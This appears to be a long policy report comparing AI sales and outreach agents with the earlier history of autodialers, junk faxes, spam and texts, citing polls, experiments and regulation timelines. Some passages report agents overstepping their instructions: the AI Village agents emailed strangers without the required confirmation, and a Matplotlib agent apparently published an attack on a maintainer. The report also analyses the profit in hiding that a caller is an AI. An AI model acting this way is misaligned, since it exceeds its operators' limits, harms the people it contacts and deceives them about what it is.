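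An operator who sets up an agent like this risks a few dollars plus the cost of running the model. Unlike a company that bought a recorded-message dialer in 1978, the operator doesn't need to have something to sell.

It is unclear whether iLands changed anything after the complaints. The first of its emails to attract notice appeared online on August 31, and Koebler's article came out on September 15, so the public objection formed in about two weeks.

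### AI sales agents and what they do to replies

Companies sell these AI agents as "AI SDRs," after the sales development representative, a junior employee who finds possible customers and makes the first approach. Most evidence on how well they do comes from firms that sell marketing. KampaignLab's *AI Agents Are Doing Outreach* (2026) reports that volume is up 6.4 times, reply rates are down 38%, and buyers shut down 40 to 60% of AI SDR trials within 90 days. KampaignLab is itself a marketing site, so its figures deserve caution.

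If the first two figures are right and describe the same senders, those senders get about four times as many replies as before (6.4 × 0.62), even though each reply takes 61% more emails. Recipients get more than six times as much mail from them. Each sender still has a reason to send more, as in the cycle Belkins described, though Belkins's data showed a smaller fall in reply rates.

The figure for abandoned trials suggests that many buyers are disappointed. That may slow the market, though a company that drops one product after three months can easily try another.

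Individuals can do the same thing without buying a product. In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Sloan (May 2026) reported a sharp rise in emails that seemed to come from a single request to an AI to find 500 people who might promote the sender's project and write each of them a custom message. Sloan found these worse than ordinary bulk mail because they fake an interest in the recipient's work. Sloan argued that cold emails are fine if they are either sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal.

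Paul Kafasis, quoted in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox, Too* (Heer, 2026), observes that a long, well-written email used to be worth a look because somebody had spent time on it. Readers were in effect using the sender's effort as a spam filter. An AI agent can write such an email with almost no effort, so the filter stops working, and people who did spend the time lose out too. *Reader Mail* (Tanna, 2026), a software engineer's collection of such pitches, includes a plea to genuine correspondents not to be put off by it. Autodialers did something similar to the unexpected phone call, though nobody seems to have measured how much this hurt the callers people would have liked to hear from.

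### Who responded first

Recipients responded first, by complaining in public, followed by whoever could change a setting or a rule without asking anybody.

| Case | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Organizers ban unsolicited email | 1 day after the complaints, 5 weeks after the November article |
| Matplotlib | The agent's account goes quiet | About a week after the attack |
| curl | Project ends its rewards | More than a year after reports began to worsen |
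| LinkedIn | Button for reporting AI slop | More than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release |

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, added a "seems like AI slop" button on July 30, 2026. The company said it was also blocking hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day and had stopped "billions" of other automation attempts in a couple of months, according to *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). LinkedIn also withdrew its "enhance your post" tool, which had helped produce some of the content it now wanted reported. Fortune (2026) reported that a million people had clicked the button within four weeks.

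LinkedIn also removes individual agents. In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff set up a startup whose other founders and executives were AI agents. Its chief executive, an agent named Kyle Law, built a following on LinkedIn and was then banned, according to the title of Ratliff's Wired article, which is reproduced in beSpacific's *My AI Agent 'Cofounder' Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*.

Mailbox providers acted earlier, but against bulk mail. Since 2024 Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them and to offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing. The AI Village agents sent a few hundred emails in a week through ordinary accounts, far below the threshold. Google adds up mail from the same domain (the part of an address after the @), so the rule might apply to a platform whose agents all share one, but an agent that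 sets up its own mail server can use a new domain.

Software projects have begun keeping lists of trusted contributors. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool for this, in early 2026. A project keeps a text file of account names that its maintainers have vouched for, and an automatic check can close a code submission from anyone else. Projects can also use one another's lists. Opening a new account doesn't get around this check, as it did with Stenberg's bans, because nobody has vouched for the new account. The check also makes contributing harder for honest newcomers who know nobody, which open-source projects have usually tried to avoid.

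Governments have done little specifically about AI-written email. American spam law lets a company email strangers until they opt out, so much of this mail is legal. Lawmakers who have acted on AI have mostly required disclosure, which would not have prevented the first complaints. The email to Pike carried a notice that it came from an AI system, and the iLands and Schneier agents introduced themselves as AI. Disclosure rules would help more with the emails that Sloan and Kafasis complain of, which are written to look as if they came from an attentive human.

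Private rules are also quicker to correct. The curl project moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub when it ended the rewards, decided that was a mistake, and moved them back on March 1 (*curl security moves again*, 2026). The correction took a month, while the FCC's exemption for recorded calls to customers lasted twenty years. But a project or platform can protect only its own users, and a rejected sender can go elsewhere.

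### Identifying agents and refusing them

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh calls for a way to trace each agent to an owner, legal responsibility for operators, and a duty on platforms to enforce both. The AI Village and Matplotlib cases support the idea. The AI Village emails came from the project's own domain, so Pike, Willison and others knew within hours whom to blame, and the organizers changed the rules the next day. Nobody could find the Matplotlib agent's operator, who came forward voluntarily but is still anonymous.

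The most developed technical proposal is Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for software that visits websites. It resembles STIR/SHAKEN, the signing system for telephone calls:

1. **Registration.** The agent's operator creates a pair of matching digital keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed address on its own web domain. There is no central register.
2. **Signing.** The agent signs each request to a website with the secret key and says where to find the public one. The signature expires, so a copy is soon useless.
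3. **Checking.** The website, or a company that shields it from unwanted traffic such as Cloudflare, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. **Consequence.** The website admits, slows or blocks the agent according to its own policy. An agent that doesn't sign looks like any unknown visitor, and it loses access only to websites that turn such visitors away.

Signing proves which domain an agent belongs to, but not who owns the domain or whether they behave well. It also would not have identified the Matplotlib agent, which worked through an ordinary GitHub account, so GitHub would have had to ask who was behind it. Email already has domain-level signatures, which large senders must use, but they don't show whether a person or an agent wrote the message.

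Refusing contact is harder still. Heer points out that one-off AI emails have no unsubscribe link because the recipient isn't on a list, so recipients must reply to each sender separately, as people had to ask each telemarketer to stop calling under the FCC's 1992 rules. Abramov asked the agent to pass the refusal on to every other agent in the village, which worked only because one organization ran them all.

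Heer's preferred remedy is a nominal fee for each email. Even one cent would probably end cold emailing for products that earn $20 a sale, but a sender who earns $2,000 a sale would hardly notice. At one cent each, the agent that wrote to Schneier could have sent 475 emails with its $4.75, and would probably have had to choose its recipients more carefully. Charities, clubs and anyone else with a large mailing list would also have to pay, and somebody would have to collect the fees. The work of collecting fees deterred Stenberg from charging for reports.

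### How common this is, and who was steering

The AI Village agents picked famous programmers, who have large audiences. Someone less known who liked or deleted a similar note left no public record. Case reports therefore overrepresent angry people with a following, much as the FCC's mail did in 1978. They also don't show how many messages agents sent, so they can't be used to calculate a complaint rate. The closest thing to a wider check is a social media poll that Stenberg ran in April 2026 and called unscientific. People from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same rise in AI-assisted security reports. Ruby was among those projects, although its number of reports had been flat a few months earlier.

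It is usually a matter of judgment whether a person was directing the agent. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the Matplotlib agent wrote its attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. The best evidence that the agent acted without direction is the activity log, which shows that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But the operator is anonymous and could have invented their whole version of events, including the personality file.

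People do pose as agents, so the 5% may not be too cautious. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The only evidence of the instructions given to the agent that wrote to Schneier is its own email, which a person could have written or prompted line by line. AI Village's logs are public, but it says even its agents occasionally receive suggestions by email from outsiders.

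The organizers also steered the agents more directly by asking for as many acts of kindness as possible. An agent that then sends 157 emails is following its instructions fairly closely, except for the one about confirmation. The Matplotlib agent's instructions were vaguer. According to a later comment from its account, an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a line to its prompt, but the operator could also have turned it off.

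Whether a person chose the recipient may matter less for legal responsibility than for predicting what agents will do. A company whose autodialer calls a hospital room has broken the law whether or not anyone at the company chose the number.

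## Polls and experiments on how people respond to machine callers

Someone who complains about a call from a machine may dislike the machine or may dislike getting a call they never asked for. Limiting recorded voices or requiring callers to disclose AI should satisfy most people if they object to the machine, but would leave most of the annoyance in place if they object to the uninvited call.

### The 1990 surveys

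In September 1990, the Roper Organization asked about both kinds of call in a poll that the House Energy and Commerce Committee cited the next year. Interviewers visited 2,000 adults at home, showed them a list of 19 annoying things, and asked whether each was very annoying, somewhat annoying or no bother.

| Annoyance | Rated "very annoying" |
|---|---|
| Sales call from a computer | 70% |
| Sales call from a person | 67% |
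| Survey that is really a sales pitch | 63% |
| Salesperson at the door | 54% |

The gap between the computer and the person is about 3 points, or 60 of the 2,000 respondents. It is probably not due to chance, because each respondent rated both, but it is much smaller than the 13-point gap between a salesperson on the telephone and one at the door. Both salespeople are human and uninvited, so the most likely explanation for the 13-point gap is that people got far more calls than visits. That fits the committee's view that people objected to the number of calls and to not expecting them.

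The poll may understate the dislike of machines, because "very annoying" was the top rating. Someone who found live salespeople very annoying and recordings far worse had to rate both the same. Many respondents were also rating machine calls they rarely received. In Bell Atlantic's survey, 35% to 49% of customers, depending on the state, mentioned sales calls as a problem, while no more than 21% in any state mentioned computer or advertising calls.

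Ameritech's studies show that sales calls were spread unevenly. In March 1990 it estimated that 68% of its Ohio customers would get at least one sales call in a year. About one in six of those would get more than 50, and a few would get as many as 760, or two a day. Someone called that often has a grievance whether or not a machine places the calls. Most of the annoyance in 1990 seems to have come from being called at all, though the surveys can't settle this because the telephone companies did not measure how much each call bothered people.

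### What disclosure does to sales

People's buying decisions depend much more on whether they think the caller is human. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a human worker or a chatbot, and varied whether the chatbot disclosed that it was a bot. The callers followed a tight script and offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal.

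A chatbot that did not disclose that it was a machine sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, which would put it roughly level with an inexperienced salesperson. Customers who knew were curt, ended the calls sooner, and rated the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the software was the same.

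Nobody in the experiment had asked to be called, so the drop is a reaction to the machine alone. This is consistent with the Roper result, since people can find both human and machine callers very annoying and still hear a person out, perhaps because cutting off a person feels rude. But the customers already had loans with the company, so they were a friendlier audience than strangers, and the software was years older than today's language models. The drop was smaller when the chatbot disclosed later in the call that it was a machine, and among customers who had used AI before.

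A second experiment found a much smaller effect. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a test with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. The platform's chatbot dispatcher called 11,000 drivers, and disclosing the chatbot at the start cut the probability of a response by about 11%. The drivers were already on the platform and the calls offered them paid work, so they had more reason to keep listening than someone hearing a sales pitch. The experiment also measured responses rather than purchases, and responding is a smaller commitment than buying.

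Xu and colleagues then gave the chatbot interjections and filler words, like the "um" that upset people about Google's Duplex. Responses rose by 5.6%, conversations lasted 24.9% longer, and drivers were 10.1% more likely to show that they intended to accept a load. The additions also helped when the chatbot had disclosed what it was. A company could therefore obey a disclosure rule and recover some of the lost business by making the voice sound more human.

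Experiments of this kind may become rarer. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a randomized trial of AI sales chat on websites, both AI agents identified themselves in the greeting, in line with the California and European rules. That was the responsible choice, but it means the trial can't show how disclosure affected sales.

### Debt collection, job interviews and surveys

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese consumer lender that phones people who are late with a payment. The AI caller's voice was easy to recognize as synthetic, so borrowers didn't need to be told it was a machine. In one test group of people late for the second time, the lender randomly assigned half to human callers throughout and half to the AI for four days before humans took over.

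On the first call they answered, borrowers who got the AI were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds than those who got a human caller, but their conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average. The share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower. In 22% of the AI's calls, the software ended the conversation after a long silence, so people could stop taking part without hanging up.

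After human callers took over on the sixth day, most of the difference in money collected disappeared within a month. A small gap lasted all year, and borrowers who had first heard from the AI were one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve payments. Choi and colleagues think a promise to a machine feels less binding. Alternatively, these borrowers may have learned that the lender's early calls had few consequences. The AI sorted answers into seven categories and replied from scripts, so a current agent might do better.

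In a European study across 11 countries, people reacted to scripted debt collection calls from a human or an AI voice and felt less judged by the AI, according to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*. Feeling less judged makes such a call easier for the debtor, but it probably also makes the call easier to ignore.

People are more willing to talk to machines when they have something to gain. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent disclosed that it was an AI at the start, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Only 5% of the applicants the AI interviewed ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Among those offered a choice, 78% picked the AI.

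Job applicants found the AI interviewer less natural than a human one but rated the interviews about the same overall. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 12% more likely to get a job offer. Five percent refused the AI interview. The share of strangers who would refuse an AI sales call is probably far higher, since an applicant who refuses may lose the chance of a job.

In a 2000 study cited by *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), 24% of people quit partway through a survey by an automated voice, compared with 2% for human interviewers. Newer systems seem to do better. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) knew they were dealing with an AI and still rated it above the midpoint for friendliness, clarity and impartiality. They had agreed to be interviewed, though, so they were probably more patient than people who get cold calls.

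When customers contact a company for help, the gap between artificial and human service agents is also often smaller than people might expect. Holger Roschk of the Aalborg University Business School and three other researchers found this by combining 327 experiments with almost 282,000 participants.

None of these experiments varied both the caller and whether people had asked for the contact, so they cannot cleanly separate the two objections. They also do not show how strangers react to a cold call from a current voice agent. The closest test on record is *Justification for AI Use*, a trial that Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered at the University of Cologne. An agent built on a language model was to phone 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments, and half would hear why the company was using AI, for example that it meant an earlier appointment. The public registry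 has no results, and the people called were again existing customers.

### What people tell pollsters about AI callers

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, came closest to separating people's reactions to the machine from their reactions to the purpose of the contact. They recruited 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain and asked each to name an issue they cared about. Each person then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign used a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

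| Change on a seven-point scale, US sample | AI instead of a person | Persuading instead of informing |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| Sense of threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.87 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.42 |
| Willingness to take part | No clear change | No clear change |

The British results were similar, except that persuasion also made people slightly less willing to take part. People therefore object to the machine itself about as strongly as they object to an attempt to change their minds, although a persuasive campaign felt much more like a threat to their freedom. Using AI did not strengthen the objection to persuasion or change people's willingness to take part. Willingness averaged 3.6 out of 7 in the American sample, so many people were unenthusiastic about any campaign contact.

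These are reactions to a description, and people might respond differently if the phone rang at dinner or if they learned only afterward that the caller was an AI. *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (ADM+S Centre, May 2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who took several minutes to realize that "Daniel," who wanted to discuss property, was software. Jean Burgess, a media researcher at the center, said AI was "supercharging something that was already happening with endless cold calls."

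Commercial polls on disclosure call for more caution. Answering Service Care, which sells human call answering, surveyed consumers and 250 small-business owners. According to its summary for the International Franchise Association, eight in ten Americans want to know whether they are talking to a human or an AI, and 22% would hang up immediately on an AI. The firm also analyzed over a million calls and reported that 4% of callers gave up with humans, compared with up to nearly 25% with disclosed AI. The firm profits when businesses distrust AI, and the 25% figure is a maximum, so rates elsewhere could be much lower.

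More surprisingly, the firm's later survey, *Should This Call Be AI or Human?*, found that telling callers an AI was answering raised their stated comfort by four to five points in every region. In Luo's experiment, disclosure cut purchases by about 80%. Both results can be true, because one reason people like being told is that it lets them end the call.

Support for legislation is higher than any of these figures. AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, surveyed 1,888 adults aged 50 and over online in June 2025, and 86% thought Congress should do more to stop scam and illegal calls. The QUIET Act, a bill against illegal and AI-voice robocalls, was supported by 88% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 79% of independents. AARP had endorsed the House version two months earlier. Its questions were about fraud, and 84% of respondents were worried about scammers faking voices. Few people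 would defend scammers, so the survey is weak evidence of whether respondents would restrict an honest company's AI caller.

People can avoid AI callers without having strong feelings about AI. In a survey from the winter of 2025–26, reported by Telecompetitor, Americans received an average of 10 unwanted calls a week. Hiya, which ran the survey and sells protection against such calls, said this had led many of them to ignore unfamiliar numbers altogether. People who do that also miss honest callers, human or machine, and never hear a disclosure that the caller is an AI.

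Annoyance, hang-ups, purchases and support for a law can therefore lead to different conclusions about how people respond to machine callers. A company could conclude from hang-ups alone that nobody minds its AI caller, while a legislator could conclude from polls alone that everybody does.

### The incentive to hide the machine

If disclosure cuts sales as much as it did in Luo's experiment, it can make a campaign unprofitable. Suppose an AI caller that doesn't disclose that it is an AI makes one sale per 100 calls, each sale earns $20, and a one-minute call costs the list price of 7.5 cents. At one minute each, 100 calls cost $7.50, so the campaign would lose money if disclosure cut sales by more than 62.5%.

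| Per 1,000 calls | Undisclosed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 | 2 |
| Profit on sales before call costs | $200 | $40 |
| Cost of calls | $75 | $75 |
| Result | $125 gain | $35 loss |

The loss would be smaller in practice, because the software charges by the minute and people who know they are talking to a machine hang up sooner. If calls still cost the full price, a campaign that discloses would break even only if it could make one sale in 54 calls without disclosure, compared with one in 270 for a campaign that doesn't disclose. With the 11% drop from the trucking study, the campaign in the table would still make more than $100 per 1,000 calls, so the incentive not to disclose depends heavily on who is called and why.

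PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported in October that 62% of small-business owners feared losing money if customers hung up after learning they were talking to an AI. Temple University's Fox School, where Luo teaches, announced the 2019 experiment under the headline *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot*.

Companies are less likely to comply with a rule that AI callers must identify themselves as AI than they were with the Do Not Call list. The list mostly stopped them from calling people who were unlikely to buy, but a disclosure rule would lose them sales among the people most likely to buy. A disclosure rule is also harder to enforce, because people on the list know at once when they get a sales call they shouldn't have, while people fooled by an AI voice don't know they have anything to complain about.

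In the example, hiding the machine is worth about 16 cents a call. At $500 per claim under the TCPA, claims would cancel that gain only if people won one for about every 3,100 calls. Even if people won claims as often as they report unwanted robocalls to the FTC, about once in 17,000 calls, the cost would be only 3 cents a call. Large class actions could outweigh the gain for a company with money. For smaller callers, the European Union's duty on software suppliers looks more promising than waiting for complaints.

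Disclosure may also lead people to refuse offers that would benefit them. The software in Luo's experiment sold loans as well as a proficient worker when customers didn't know what it was. Customers who knew turned down what was apparently a good offer, and some of them may have lost money because of a prejudice. But a company can rarely show that its offer is good for the person it calls, and people may reasonably care whether the caller can understand their situation or be held to what it says.

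The incentive may weaken as people get used to talking to AI, since Luo's customers with earlier experience of it reacted less strongly. Fraud could strengthen the incentive by making AI seem riskier. In both of Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's samples, the AI campaigner most damaged the campaign's reputation among people who already thought AI was risky, and the average respondent rated that risk at about 5 out of 7.

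## Other automated channels and other countries: how long regulation took

The federal government took fifteen years to regulate autodialers. That looks slow, but one case can't show what is typical. The closest American comparisons are fax advertising, commercial email and marketing texts, which also let senders reach many strangers cheaply.

### Fax advertising

Fax machines printed whatever arrived, on paper their owners had bought. The Alaska House State Affairs Committee's *Recap of HB 232* (1990), a file on a bill to ban unsolicited fax advertisements, includes clippings that show why sellers liked the method. One advertiser claimed that 6.75% of recipients responded, compared with the usual 1%. Mr. Fax, a California supplier of fax paper, gave a camera to customers who sent in 100 new fax numbers. It built a list of 500,000 numbers and sent 60,000 advertisements a week. Fax paper cost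 up to ten cents a sheet, so if each advertisement was one page, recipients spent up to $6,000 a week printing Mr. Fax's advertisements.

An Anchorage man who had 750 health insurance offers faxed out said that about 25 people were interested, half a dozen asked him to stop and two were "completely irate." The other 700 or so presumably threw the page away, though they had paid for the paper.

On March 16, 1989, no state had a law on junk faxes. Two months later Connecticut and Maryland did, partly because the industry's lobbying backfired. The National Fax Users Committee urged businesses to fax their objections to the governors. The faxes jammed the Connecticut governor's machine for hours while his office was waiting for flood reports, and he signed the bill. Maryland's governor received more than 340 faxes in a day and signed too. Lawrence Wiser, one of the Maryland bill's sponsors, had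 also sponsored the state's 1978 law on recorded-message dialers.

The committee mainly argued that asking permission would cost at least $1.50 a message, or $6,000 a year for an average company sending 4,000 faxes. The annual figure counts every fax as an unsolicited advertisement.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee wanted to keep fax advertising legal and have the FCC write limits on it. The final act of 1991 instead banned unsolicited fax advertisements. But in a footnote to its 1992 rules, the FCC exempted faxes to anyone a company had done business with. In 2003 it decided to require signed permission for those faxes too, but postponed the change. In 2005 Congress wrote the exemption into law and gave recipients a right to opt out.

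Nobody seems to have counted junk faxes, so complaints are the only evidence of what happened next. The FCC recorded about 2,200 in 2000 and over 46,000 in 2005, according to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2006). An online form had made complaining easier, which explains some of the rise. From 2000 through 2005, the FCC sent 261 warnings, covering just over 1% of the complaints. It fined six repeat offenders a total of $6.9 million, and the Justice Department collected none of it. FCC staff considered only complaints with a copy of the fax attached, but the agency's guidance didn't mention this requirement. It ruled out about 60% of the complaints filed in 2005.

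The Congressional Research Service (2007) reported 47,704 junk fax complaints for the year from July 2005, so the numbers had stopped rising sharply. Emanuel (2025) reported for NPR, in *Many offices and professionals see a rise in spam paper faxes*, that complaints had risen again, with 40% more in 2024 than in 2022. The rise went mostly unnoticed because most people have given up fax machines, but pharmacies and doctors still use them. One New York dermatologist had to postpone a surgery because his staff threw out a blood test result along with the junk faxes.

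### Commercial email

In early May 1978, Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, sent the first known commercial bulk email. It invited several hundred users of Arpanet, the government research network that preceded the internet, to product demonstrations in California. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* reproduces the message and the replies. Within days, the officer who managed the network called the email "a flagrant violation" of a rule that limited Arpanet to official business, and his agency telephoned Thuerk's boss to complain. Some users, however, thought the advertisement was more relevant than the baby announcements that colleagues sent around.

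Templeton thinks the rule was known well enough to prevent significant spam for many years. A single agency ran the network and knew who was on it, which made a private rule easy to enforce.

Spam in the modern sense began in 1994, when two immigration lawyers, Canter and Siegel, advertised their services across thousands of online discussion groups. InformationWeek's *Lovely Wonderful Spam* traces the use of the word "spam" for unsolicited commercial email to that year, though the lawyers posted their message publicly rather than emailing it. Lawmakers took notice in 1997, when they proposed bans in Congress and five states, none of which passed, according to Sorkin's *Spam Legislation in the United States*.

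Nevada did pass a milder law, *Senate Bill No. 13* (1997), approved on July 8. The law now lets people sue over an emailed advertisement unless the sender had their consent, had dealt with them before or labeled the message properly.

By July 2003, 35 states had spam laws. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Laws Fail to Suppress Spam* (2003) found that only Delaware had an opt-in rule, and that the state had not successfully prosecuted anyone. Sorkin, who taught spam law in Chicago, said most of the state laws "legitimize spam as long as you don't also commit fraud." Congress took a similar approach that December in the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets companies email strangers until told to stop but bars them from disguising who they are. The act also overrode most state laws, including a California opt-in law that was about to take effect.

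### Why Congress banned one and allowed the other

Congress justified the fax ban by saying that recipients paid for the paper and toner and that an incoming advertisement kept their machine busy. It had little evidence to support this. FindLaw's *The Constitution and Spam* describes a court ruling that Congress had not considered any data on what it cost to receive a fax. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2003 and upheld the ban.

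Early critics of email also objected to what it cost recipients. The U.S. Senate's 1997 bill *S 771* cited the internet and long-distance charges that people often paid to collect their messages. But by 2003 many people paid a flat monthly fee, and an unwanted email didn't stop other messages from arriving. Internet providers bore much of the remaining cost, which customers couldn't see.

Cost can't be the whole explanation, because Europe faced the same technology but chose an opt-in rule instead. The American Bar Association's *Privacy Regulation* (2002) reported the choice under the headline "The EU Opts For 'Opt-In.'" The number of American businesses that stood to lose from regulation probably mattered more. Few companies depended on fax advertising in 1991, and the offices receiving it were businesses themselves. By 2003, firms of every size sold by email. When the FTC asked for comments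 in 2004 on a do-not-email list, it received 7,147, and over 6,000 were form letters from real estate agents opposed to the idea.

### What reduced the spam people see

CAN-SPAM did not reduce the volume of spam at first. Six months later, eWeek, a trade magazine, reported wide agreement among industry experts that spam had increased.

Congress had also asked the FTC whether it could repeat the success of the Do Not Call list, then a year old. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) concluded that it couldn't. The email system checks only the recipient's address, so a sender can invent everything else, and investigators would rarely find out who had broken the rules. A list would also have helped spammers by giving them confirmed email addresses, which are worth money, whereas anyone can guess valid telephone numbers by dialing in sequence. The agency feared creating a "National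 Do Spam List." It recommended authentication, a way to prove which domain a message came from, because filters and investigators both needed it.

That advice has held up well. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and the security firm Kaspersky estimated that spam still made up nearly half of all email sent in 2024. If both are roughly right, most of the improvement people notice comes from filtering, since the spam is still being sent. The law has helped less, and mostly with companies that can be found. It gave people an unsubscribe link that lawful senders have to respect, and it gave providers and prosecutors grounds to sue some of those who don't.

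Researchers were already working on email filters by January 1989, when Forbes described an MIT project, led by Thomas Malone, that sorted incoming email by rules the recipient had set. Malone also suggested charging strangers to reach a mailbox. The FTC considered making senders pay too and agreed it would help, but it couldn't say who should pay, how much, or who would collect the money.

### Marketing texts

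In July 2003 the FCC decided that a text counts as a call, which brought texts under the 1991 act's existing restrictions on autodialed calls to cellphones. By then an Arizona man, Rodney Joffe, had sued a mortgage company over texts it sent him in 2001, and California's ban on most unsolicited text advertisements had taken effect that January. CAN-SPAM required the FCC to regulate messages sent to phones through email addresses, and in 2004 the agency made senders of those messages get consent. The same statute therefore led to opt-out rules for email to computers but opt-in rules for messages to phones, where many people then paid for each message.

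Those rules did not keep criminals away. In 2025, texts and emails were each a more common contact method than phone calls in fraud reports to the FTC, according to Altwlkany and colleagues. The median loss was $1,000 for a text and $1,835 for a call.

### The lags compared

| Channel | First commercial use | First organized complaint | First state rule | First federal rule | Regulatory lag (state; federal) |
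|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded-message dialer | 1976 | August 1977 | March 1978 | December 1991 | 2 years; 15 years |
| Fax advertising | By July 1988 | January 1989 | May 1989 | December 1991 | 10 months; 3½ years |
| Commercial email | 1994 | 1997 | July 1997 | December 2003 | 3 years; nearly 10 years |
| Marketing texts | By 2001 | By 2002 | January 2003 | July 2003 | 2 years; 2 years |

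The fax row uses a Newsweek report on junk faxes, the earliest dated account in the Alaska file, as its starting point and the first state bills as the first organized complaint. Some advertisers had certainly started sooner. If we count from 1985, when fax machines were still unusual in offices, the lags become about four years and nearly seven.

The choice of starting date matters most for email. Counting from Thuerk's message in 1978 gives a state lag of 19 years and a federal lag of 25, but for most of that time there was almost no spam to regulate. For the dialer, counting from Baer's petition instead of the first sale shortens the state lag to seven months and leaves the federal one at 14 years. For texts, there was arguably no federal lag, since the 1991 act came ten years before the messages Joffe sued over.

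The rows are also not fully independent, because the dialer, fax and text entries all depend on the same federal act. Congress regulated faxes within a few years because it was already writing a rule about telephones. Regulating faxes alone might have taken much longer. The table therefore covers only two federal laws, one passed after fifteen years of complaints about dialers and the other after nearly ten years of spam.

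State rules are better evidence, because several legislatures acted separately. Their lags run from ten months to about three years.

### Telephone rules abroad

Britain, Australia, Canada and India all let people opt out of live sales calls through a national list. Britain made its list legally binding in 1999, four years before the American one opened. Australia and India followed in 2007 and Canada in 2008. Cullen International, a research firm, found in 2021 that Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico also had lists, and that Brazil's was a voluntary scheme run by telephone companies. There is no record of when dialers first went on sale in each country, so any estimate of how long these rules took would be a guess.

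Germany requires consent even for live sales calls. Its highest civil court ruled in 1970 that unrequested sales calls to people's homes were unfair competition, several years before anyone sold a recorded-message dialer. Legislators added fines in 2009. Britain has moved partway toward the German position, requiring consent since 2018 for calls about compensation claims and since 2019 for most calls about pensions.

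It is hard to measure whether opt-in works better than opt-out. Germany's network regulator received nearly 80,000 complaints about sales calls in 2021, a record at the time. Americans filed 5.0 million complaints with the FTC in fiscal 2021, about 16 times as many per person. But the American total includes complaints about robocalls from criminals, who would ignore either kind of rule, and complaining may be easier in one country than in the other.

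A more widely quoted comparison appears to be wrong. Galexia's *Emerging Best Practice in Do Not Call Registers* (2009) says Americans on the list got 6 unwanted calls a month and those off it got 30. Both figures seem to come from people on the list, who told Customer Care Alliance in 2004 how many calls they got before and after registering.

The best international data come from the 2026 honeypot study by Altwlkany and colleagues, who conclude that robocalls are a far more severe problem in the United States than elsewhere. About nine in ten of the study's foreign numbers received no calls that the researchers counted as robocalls. The United States has an opt-in rule for recorded sales calls, so a strict rule evidently isn't enough. A large, rich market with a common language and cheap calls may attract callers regardless of the law. The study doesn't compare opt-in countries with opt-out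 ones.

Unused numbers may also miss the worst of the problem in some places. Altwlkany and colleagues cite an estimate by Hiya, a call-protection firm, that Brazilians get 28 spam calls a month, and they put the American figure at about 7.5 robocalls a month per person. The Brazilian figure isn't limited to robocalls, so the two aren't directly comparable, but together they make it less certain that Americans get the most unwanted calls overall.

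Some newer foreign rules apply without people having to sign up. Since August 13, 2025, commercial calls in Chile have had to come from numbers with the prefix 600 if the company already deals with the person, or 809 if the call is unsolicited. People can see which kind of call it is before answering, and can ignore every 809 call. The FCC considered a special prefix for sales callers in 1992 and rejected it. India has given registered telemarketers numbers beginning with 140 for more than a decade, and its regulator is still pursuing sellers who call from ordinary numbers. Chile should expect the same problem, since the prefixes don't identify sellers who call from other numbers.

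China and Italy have introduced measures in the telephone network itself. China published its own standard for verifying caller numbers in April 2024, to apply from that November, though its official code marks it as recommended, not compulsory. Since November 2025, Italian telephone companies have rejected an average of 7.5 million calls a day from abroad that showed Italian numbers. This blocking doesn't depend on the caller's cooperation, but the count doesn't show how many of those callers then switched to real numbers, as American robocallers seem to have done.

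### The cases that left no record

The table includes only channels that annoyed enough people to produce a law, so it makes a backlash look inevitable. Schools use automated calls to announce closures, and clinics use them to remind patients of appointments. Few people objected to these calls, so there was no petition or hearing, and nobody calculates a regulatory lag for them.

The table also leaves out technologies that people hated but Congress never restricted. Pop-up advertisements irritated web users around 2000, and by the middle of that decade the main browsers blocked them by default, without any federal law. Congress still hasn't acted in such cases, so averaging the lag over regulated channels alone makes lawmakers look faster than they are.

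## Forecasts for AI agents drawn from the autodialer record

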